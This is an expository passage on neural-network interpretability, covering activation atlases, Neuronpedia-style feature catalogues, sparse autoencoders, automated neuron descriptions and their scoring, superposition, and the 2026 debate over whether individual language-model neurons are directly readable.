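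A vision transformer doesn't produce a grid of channels as InceptionV1 does. Gustav and colleagues therefore used the class token, a vector that the network carries through its layers to summarise the whole image. They took it from layer 14 of 24, because earlier layers mostly contained simple patterns and later ones became too fragmented. They arranged the vectors with t-SNE, averaged them in a grid of 10 × 10 cells, and synthesised an image for each average. Their objective was also different:

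minimise ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*\*‖²,

where *f*(*x*) is the vector that image *x* produces and *f*\* is the cell's average. This asks the image to match the length of the average as well as its direction.

Four pathologists then independently named the tissue in each synthesised image. Gustav and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.58 for the bowel tissues, 0.82 for an atlas of a few broadly different cancers, and 0.11 when the pathologists had to name the exact type in an atlas of eleven cancers.

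Gustav and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the cancers themselves, since the pathologists also disagreed more about real images of closely related types. This is probably part of the explanation, but on the bowel tissues, agreement was 0.75 for real images and 0.58 for the atlas, so the atlas images also seem to be less clear. An atlas cell that mixes several tissues would also lower the score, though.

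Four pathologists can agree on a misleading image, so their agreement doesn't show that the pictures describe the network correctly. The attributions provide a partial check. For the bowel tissues, Gustav and colleagues labelled each cell with the class to which its vectors contributed most, and these labels matched the pathologists' answers about as well as the pathologists matched one another. Gustav and colleagues still recommend treating the atlases as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations of the network's decisions.

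## Catalogues of neurons and features in language models

Catalogues give every neuron or feature its own page, so people can look up a single pattern or point a colleague to it, whereas an activation atlas shows a whole layer at once. They have become common for language models, which split text into tokens and compute an activation vector for each token at every layer. One example is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. As of October 2026, it holds more than five terabytes of activations, descriptions and other data, and users can search some 50 million features and other vectors.

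### One page of the catalogue

Feature 15316 in layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, is a fairly clear example. The data on its Neuronpedia page comes from running the model on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. The feature is active on 0.219% of tokens, which would be roughly 10,000 of them.

Readers of such a page usually look first at the top-activating examples, short passages with the active tokens shaded. A histogram shows how the activations above zero are distributed. If most of these activations are weak, the top passages illustrate only a small part of what the feature does.

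Two further lists contain the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses as the model's next word. When a feature is active, it adds a vector *d*, called its direction, to the layer's activations. At its output, the model computes a logit for every token *t* in its vocabulary, using a set of weights *u*ₜ. The number in the list is

score of token *t* = *u*ₜ · *d*.

For feature 15316, "opinions" and "views" have the highest scores, at 0.79 each, while "ough" has one of the lowest, at −0.48. The calculation skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it estimates only the feature's direct effect. The estimate is also noisy, and the ten most promoted tokens include "cèse" and "WebMethod".

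Finally, the page shows three descriptions written by different language models. GPT-4o-mini wrote "disclaimers and statements about the views and responsibilities of authors", and two versions of Gemini wrote something similar. The promoted tokens fit these descriptions, since disclaimers often contain phrases such as "the views expressed here". However, the name of the method used for the two Gemini descriptions suggests that it uses the promoted tokens as well as the passages, so those descriptions may not be independent of the tokens.

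Users can also type in their own text to see whether a feature responds, search for features by meaning, or find those most active on a given passage. They can change a feature's activation and see how the model's answers change, or use circuit tracing to graph how features influence one another. The models range from GPT-2 Small to recent ones such as Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Many functions work without descriptions, which is useful because some pages have none. For example, one Neuronpedia entry for Gemma 3 27B shows an unlabelled feature that is active on 4.8% of tokens and promotes "and" and "the".

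### Turning activation vectors into features

Most collections on Neuronpedia consist of features from sparse autoencoders. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred such features to neurons because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A catalogue page for this neuron would need at least four labels, and the neuron's activation alone wouldn't show which of them applied.

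One possible cause is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If so, the features are still present in the activation vector, and another program might be able to separate them. A sparse autoencoder tries to write each activation vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ.

Here *b* is a fixed vector, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the feature's activation. A first set of weights, the encoder, computes the activations:

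*f*ᵢ(*x*) = max(0, *w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ are learned numbers for each feature. The maximum ensures that activations are never negative. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*),

where *x̂* is the reconstruction on the right-hand side of the first formula. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features.

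A layer with two units shows why the second term is necessary. Suppose the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and *b* is zero. It can write the activation vector (3, 4) exactly as either 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The feature activations add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is smaller when the autoencoder uses the single feature. The directions must all have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. The penalty also pushes activations slightly below their correct values. With *λ* = 0.1, the total is lowest when the third feature's activation is 4.95 instead of 5.

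Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers mainly studied one with 4,096. During training, some features stopped responding to anything, like the dead units described earlier, so the researchers periodically reset them to match vectors that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

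They had also considered training language models without superposition, but concluded that this would not remove polysemantic neurons. Suppose a model has only one neuron, which is either on or off, and its training text contains four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to one situation, the model predicts that word perfectly but otherwise gives three words equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to two situations, the model always gives two words equal probability, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

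Newer autoencoders limit the number of active features in other ways. The one behind the disclaimer page has 16,384 features, of which about 78 are active on an average token. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* includes autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. It uses a training technique meant to correct some flaws in the previous collection.

A catalogue of features depends on its autoencoder, though. The autoencoder reconstructs activation vectors only approximately, so the catalogue omits part of each one. An autoencoder of a different size also finds different features in the same layer. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description.

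### Writing and scoring descriptions

A single layer can have tens of thousands of features, far more than people can label by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for automating the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, together with the activation for each token, and wrote a short description. A simulator, which was also GPT-4, then read only the description and some passages, and predicted each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the actual activations *a* and the predictions *s*:

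*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²),

where *ā* and *s̄* are averages over all tokens. Suppose the actual activations for four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4. If the simulator predicts 0, 0, 4 and 2, the correlation is a perfect 1, because only the pattern counts and not the overall level. If it predicts 0, 8, 8 and 0, the correlation is about 0.3.

OpenAI applied the method to about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The average score was only 0.151, as Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research laboratory Transluce note in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They used an improved version of the method to describe all 458,752 neurons in the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

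Transluce's main change was to generate many descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron, the passages that activated it most were in English, Russian and Italian and covered unrelated subjects. Four of five sample descriptions, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86. For the final catalogue, a version of GPT-4o-mini that Transluce had trained to describe neurons wrote 25 descriptions for each one. The simulator was also specially trained, and its small size kept the cost to about 4.6 cents per neuron, or about $21,000 in total.

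Neurons in this model can have negative activations, so Choi and colleagues described each neuron's highest and lowest activations separately. One neuron's highest activations came from passages with words such as "east" and "Eastern", and its lowest from passages about places on the Pacific coast of North America. A page showing only the highest activations would leave out the Pacific coast passages.

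One of the researchers also wrote descriptions for 100 random neurons, taking about 3.6 minutes on each and revising them in response to the simulator's scores. On new passages, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The program had an advantage, because it chose from 25 attempts per neuron and the person from about three. The simulator had also been trained on similar automatic descriptions and might have favoured their style. With a simulator that had no such training, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions therefore seem about as good as one expert's quick attempts, but the absolute scores depend heavily on the simulator. It is also unclear how much of the improvement over OpenAI's 0.151 comes from better descriptions, because the simulator, the model and the passages all changed.

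Different explainers can also give the same feature quite different labels. For one feature, Neuronpedia lists "references to specific individuals or characters in narratives", "that start with capitalized letters" and "names or identifiers". These overlap, and a reader could test which fits best by typing a capitalised word that isn't a name. For another, it lists a label about scientific concepts beside "Formula 1, Circuits, Conspiracy", with no score for either.

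An explainer may also be too general for the model it describes. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that existing explainers produced labels such as "snippets of code" for a model that OpenAI trained only on Python code. That label applies to everything the model reads. An explainer written for Python gave more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable".

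### Maps and rankings of features

Search helps only people who already know what they are looking for, so several recent tools arrange features for browsing. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents one such tool, Concept Explorer, and tries it on 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small language model. A language model described each feature, and another program turned the descriptions into vectors, with similar descriptions close together. Concept Explorer links neighbouring vectors and simulates random walks along the links. The features the walks visit most often become landmarks on an overview map drawn with UMAP. When a user selects a landmark, the program draws a new map of the features around it.

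In the example, a region of punctuation features contained a rare feature for dashes and list markers, which would be hard to find on a single crowded map. But the map arranges features by their descriptions, not their activations or directions, so a feature with a wrong description ends up in the wrong place. In the region for programming and symbols, one feature's description covers file extensions such as "yml" together with the words "eyes, dry, nasal". The feature's position on the map doesn't show whether it is polysemantic or poorly described.

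*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the SAE Semantic Explorer, which starts from a list of concepts that people have chosen. One list has 1,448 concepts in 53 categories, such as food and animals. For each concept, the tool retrieves the Gemma-2-2B features whose Neuronpedia descriptions are similar enough to it. It then shows the features' directions in a UMAP map and a graph, side by side. Like TopoAct's graph, this one has lines between groups that share members, but its groups are overlapping balls that cover the directions in the original space.

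This graph helps readers notice errors in the map. For example, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, but the map distorted their distance. Another node, where the topics of food and animals overlap, contained features for sugar, honey and bees. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the retrieval step still depends on the descriptions. A search for "fox" returned features for Fox News in successive layers, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour.

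The developers of both tools support them with examples they chose themselves, so there is no evidence yet that people find more with a map than with a search box.

SAEfarer, by contrast, went through a small user trial. It analyses models that sort texts into classes and ranks features by how they relate to the model's errors. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to a model that labels news articles as world, sports, business or science and technology. If a feature is active in 200 articles and the model labels 30 of them as business when they are about science, the feature scores 15% for that error. Developers can then start with the features that score highest for an error they care about.

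Five doctoral students who study interpretability each spent 30 minutes exploring the news model with SAEfarer. They generally found the rankings helpful but had several complaints. The passages were too short to show whether the model or the article's official label was wrong. When a user pasted such a passage into the test box, the feature's activations could differ from those on display, because words outside the passage had influenced the displayed activations. Some features had no clear meaning. The students also wanted to see which features are active together, which separate pages don't show. Kerrigan and colleagues intended the study as a pilot and did not compare SAEfarer with another tool.

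### Reading a whole activation vector

Instead of splitting a vector into features and labelling each one, two methods from 2026 turn the whole vector into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to write a text about an activation vector *h*, and another to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training minimises

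‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt vector, so the text has to carry information about *h*. The rebuilt vectors account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. When Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the text already mentioned a rabbit, the word that ends its second line. Nothing in the objective requires the texts to be true, however, and they sometimes invent details, such as the name of a king in a passage that mentions only a dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts became more informative during training. A later test on a smaller scale, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, found the opposite for plausibility, which fell from 21% to 7.6% in training when the system started from plausible texts.

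The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces a ranked list of words. It estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would change the model's final vector, at the same token and at all later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J* for each layer. Multiplying an activation vector by *J* and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Unlike the simpler lists on catalogue pages, the method accounts for the layers between the activation and the output. However, it covers only concepts that a single token can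 express, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

### One neuron in four datasets

A neuron's label may describe the dataset more than the neuron, even when the label is clear and the passages supporting it are convincing. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. The ten or so Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described events, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have reached a simple but wrong account of the neuron.

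To see how common this is, two readers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random or came from the top of some ranking. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

They also ranked sentences by random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Both readers found patterns in 82% of these sets of top-ranked sentences, about as often as for neurons. So in BERT, a pattern in a neuron's top examples is not evidence that the neuron has a special role. In image classifiers, by contrast, Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of channels matched far fewer concepts than single channels did.

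Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how the vectors are arranged. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Suppose sentences are points on a page, with Quora questions at the top and sentences from novels at the bottom, and a neuron's activation is how far right a sentence lies. The rightmost questions lie near one another, so they are probably about similar things. The same is true of the rightmost sentences from the novels. But the two groups are far apart and may have nothing in common. The researchers recommend testing every label on several datasets.

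Some neurons may be less prone to this. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one next word should behave more consistently, and reports that each set of top prompts in its experiments came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one type of text.

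### What the top examples leave out

Scores from a simulator should catch bad labels, but they can miss a common kind of error. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of OpenAI's descriptions, drawn at random from about 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. They treated each description as a prediction that the neuron is active on everything it covers and on nothing else. A language model wrote sentences containing words that fit the description, and the researchers also collected text on which the neuron was active. They then computed

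precision = (cases that fit the description and activate the neuron) / (all cases that fit the description)

recall = (cases that fit the description and activate the neuron) / (all cases that activate the neuron).

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. So the neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the words that fitted their descriptions, and half of the text that activated them did not fit. One neuron was described as responding to "days of the week", but it responded to "Wednesday" and not to "Thursday", and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron for "years, specifically four-digit years" responded to 1959 but not to 2003.

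The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, however weak. Even so, these were the best descriptions by OpenAI's own measure, and the higher-scoring ones among them were not more accurate.

Huang and colleagues show how a wrong description can get a perfect score. OpenAI scored each description on ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. The error shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If a share *n* of all passages does, the probability is

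1 − (1 − *n*)⁵ ≈ 5*n*.

When one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the score misses the error about 99.5% of the time, although half of the description is wrong.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 17 ways of scoring explanations on two GPT-2 models, using units whose correct explanations were known. Correlation over the full data ranked first on both models, but it ranked fifteenth when computed on only top and random examples. The drop evidently comes from the choice of examples rather than the formula.

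People who read only the top examples face the same difficulty as with image channels. For the disclaimer feature, the top 20 would cover about 0.2% of its active tokens and leave out the weaker activations that could rule out a wrong label. Choi and colleagues note that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on activations below the top range, which their descriptions might not cover. Words that should activate the feature according to its label, but don't, can also show that the label is wrong.

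### Experts check 16,384 features

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sampled examples from the full range of each feature's activations, which they divided into four bands, with five passages from each. The features came from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models described each feature, and every description received three scores. These scores measure, for example, how well another model can use the description to pick out the passages that activate the feature.

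Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with the data. They sorted features into those with adequate descriptions, those whose descriptions missed a pattern in spelling or context, and "noisy" ones whose passages had no recognisable pattern. They also looked for pairs of features that divide a concept arbitrarily. In one pair, the first feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which the second feature responded to instead. Each description looked correct by itself, so an expert could see the problem only by comparing the two pages.

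Each expert labelled only about 100 features fully, and a program extended their judgements to the rest. By this estimate, 45 to 51% of all 16,384 features have adequate descriptions and 43 to 46% are noisy. Better explainers would not help much with noisy features, because there is no pattern to describe. The cause is the autoencoder, or in some cases perhaps examples that show too little context.

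The scores did not separate these groups well. A procedure using only the scores identified just 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained, whereas the three experts identified between 67% and 87%. These figures come from 233 features that one of the researchers relabelled with help from a language model.

The estimate for the whole layer is much less certain than its narrow range suggests. On the 233 features, the experts' labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on a measure where 1 is full agreement across all categories, but the labels extended by the program scored only 0.23 to 0.29. These features were harder than average because the tool had directed the experts to ambiguous cases, so the program may have done better on other features. The study still supports the conclusion that noisy features are common in this layer and that a high score often doesn't rule out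 noise.

One expert read the descriptions before the passages and later reversed three judgements as a result. In one case, the expert rejected a description after finding few matches for the word "missing", then noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". The two experts who read the passages first did not have this problem. Kim and colleagues recommend that tools require users to look at the evidence before seeing a description.

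## Whether single neurons can be read directly

Autoencoders introduce their own errors, such as the many noisy features in Gemma-2-9B. Researchers accept these errors because most had concluded that a language model's neurons are even harder to read. In October and November 2026, several researchers disputed that conclusion.

The dispute concerns three properties that are easy to confuse. Neurons are sparse if each output depends on only a few of them. They are describable if you can predict when each one is active from a short description. They are sufficient if descriptions of the neurons and their connections explain everything important the model does. Describable neurons need not be sparse, since a model could have perfectly describable neurons and still need hundreds of thousands of them for every word.

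### Three features in two dimensions

The best-known neuron that seems hard to read directly is unit 55 in module 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit in which a car signal seemed to spread into a set of dog units. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of these units, and that later units could recover it.

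"Polysemantic" only describes what researchers see in such units. Superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, is one possible explanation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do store features this way under some conditions. Their networks compress a list of features *x* into a shorter vector *h* and then try to recover the list:

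*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of learned weights with one column, or direction, per feature, *b* is a learned number for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with more weight on important features. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but it kept more than two when the features were rare.

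A small example shows why rarity matters. Suppose *b* is zero and three equally important features, each either 0 or 1, have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

If only feature 1 is present, *h* is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers the input exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0, for a squared error of 0.5. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out, and the network outputs 0, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 1, for a squared error of 3.

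If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average error is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p*³ × 3 = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³.

The alternative is to store two features exactly and always guess *p* for the third, which gives an average error of *p*(1 − *p*).

| Probability of each feature | Error with three features stored | Error with two features stored |
|---|---|---|
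| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Storing all three features is better whenever *p* is below one third, and much better when the features are rare. But then neither number in *h* stands for a single feature. The first changes with all three features, and the second is 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3. If the layers of a real model worked like this, anyone labelling the neurons one by one would be labelling mixtures of features.

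Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that most studies of superposition use rare, uncorrelated features, and that correlations between features change how a network arranges them.

### A second look at the classic examples

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has withdrawn the 2020 conclusions. In an informal essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued as a working hypothesis that the field had misread both InceptionV1 examples.

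*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on Nick Cammarata's essay, describes the new readings. The cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox and the spray from a fireboat, and round shapes suppress it. The supposed dog units respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, including cars seen from the front, and the signal then goes to separate circuits for cars and for dogs. According to Cammarata, no later unit uses the combination that was supposed to hide the car.

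Cammarata blames the earlier pictures for part of the confusion. ImageNet contains so many dogs that the synthesis loop tends to drift towards them, whatever the unit detects. 高 reports that the new pictures come from a loop that stays close to the activations real photographs produce inside the network. This addresses the weakness Geirhos and colleagues found, that synthesised images reach the right output through different units than photographs do.

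The V-shape interpretation is plausible, but a more general description will always fit more of the examples that prompted it. A stricter test would use new images, such as V shapes drawn on a blank background and cats whose outlines contain no V. The evidence on the car circuit is stronger because Cammarata's team also ablated parts of it.

Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find the mixture arbitrary, although each step made sense. Under superposition, by contrast, a network can combine features merely because they rarely occur together.

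InceptionV1's last layer had seemed the hardest to interpret, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the network's design that made its later layers hard to train. When the network was retrained at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that have since become standard, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds of car.

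These judgements of legibility are Cammarata's own. When Zimmermann and colleagues had crowd workers predict the responses of units, the workers did slightly worse on newer network designs than on InceptionV1. The nine models tested did not include the retrained network, so the two results don't contradict each other. They do show why the improvement needs a test with outside readers.

In another experiment that 高 describes, Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, each covered a broader category, and one replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an early layer is an unlikely place to find superposition. Curves are common in photographs, and in the toy model, sharing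 neurons helps only when features are rare.

### Two poles per neuron

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A transformer carries a vector for each token through all its layers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. The neurons in question sit in a part of each layer called the MLP. In the Qwen models, a neuron computes

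*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

Both *g* and *u* are weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. SiLU(*g*) is close to *g* when *g* is large and close to zero when *g* is very negative, so *g* acts as a gate. When *g* = 3, the activation *a* is about 5.7 for *u* = 2 and −5.7 for *u* = −2. When *g* = −3, the gate is nearly closed, and *u* = 2 gives only −0.28. The neuron then adds *a* × *w* to the residual stream, where *w* is a fixed vector. Its positive and negative poles therefore change the residual stream in opposite directions and can have different functions, as in the neuron for "east" and the Pacific coast that Choi and colleagues found.

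Counting poles separately makes neurons look cleaner. The networks studied by Elhage and colleagues first shared dimensions by placing two features at opposite ends of the same direction. A neuron that stored two unrelated features this way would count as two poles with one feature each. This is reasonable for reading the neuron, because the sign shows which feature is present. But a high share of clean poles doesn't rule out every form of superposition.

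The 90% figure also depends on how the auditor counts a neuron's jobs. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has more jobs if the auditor includes weak activations or counts ships and steam engines separately. Similar idioms in two languages could count as one job or two. In small samples restricted to strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

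Errors by the auditing tool can also lower the figure. Some texts that activated the *Titanic* neuron seemed unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it processed only the preceding text. Cammarata considers the percentage a rough indication and gives it mainly because early reviewers wanted a number.

Still, older figures were much lower. In 2023, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 on the rubric Bricken and colleagues used, and about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by OpenAI's most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since, so the numbers can't show how much of the improvement is due to the neurons themselves.

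### How many neurons each token needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) followed the essay with measurements of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is a coauthor, and Goodfire published an online atlas of the neurons with the paper.

The model is a mixture of experts, so each layer has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Another block, the shared expert, is always on. To test sparsity, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest activations among the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons per token in each layer. Zeroing the other 92.2% raised the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, by only 2.9%.

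So the weak activations together matter little for an average prediction, but an average can hide large increases in loss on a few tokens. The same 2.9% would result if the loss nearly quadrupled on one token in 100 and stayed the same on the rest. A developer looking for a rare fault cares about that one token.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It counted how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

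| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from setting the budget at 2.9% of the model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so their budget is smaller in absolute terms. For example, it is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 but 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. Staying within a smaller budget requires more neurons. This is unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise, though, and nobody can read 286,000 neurons for each token, even if each neuron is clear on its own.

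The study also qualifies the original figure, because Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. When it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if a program ranks all the neurons together and keeps as few as the budget allows.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons seemed unusually selective because their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. But they looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router, grouped the tokens, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That model's router depends much less on which token it receives, so the objection may not apply there.

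These counts cover everything the model needs to predict text in general, but explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features learned by sparse autoencoders, which removes one of the usual reasons for preferring those features.

### What a description can predict

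Tigges and colleagues study polysemanticity by looking at what a neuron does rather than which texts activate it. For each strong activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones it affects, then group similar cases into modes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

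AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In a detection test, a language model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would be active in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This shows that the descriptions contain real information, but random passages make the test fairly easy. The label "days of the week", which Huang and colleagues found to be wrong for one neuron, would probably pass, because few random passages mention the days that neuron doesn't respond to.

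The judge's accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron is seldom active. Suppose a neuron is active in 1% of passages, and the judge is right about 95% of both active and inactive ones. In 10,000 passages, it would correctly identify 95 of the 100 active ones but wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so about five out of six flagged passages would be false alarms.

The simulation test is more demanding, because it asks whether errors in the description matter to the model. The researchers ablate a neuron, which raises the loss, and then replace its activations with values that a language model predicts from the description, token by token. They compare the improvement with the most that could be restored:

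recovery = (loss after ablation − loss with simulated activations) / (largest possible reduction in loss).

Tigges and colleagues report a score of 73% for simulations of strong activations. For example, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.012, and at most 0.010 of that could be reversed, a simulation with this score would reverse 0.0073. Unlike a correlation, the score weights each error by how much it raises the loss. It applies to replacing one neuron at a time, with the rest of the model intact. Replacing thousands of neurons at once might recover less than 73%, since the errors could add up.

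The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that they had found something the neurons respond to but, as with synthesised images, extreme examples are little help in explaining moderate activations.

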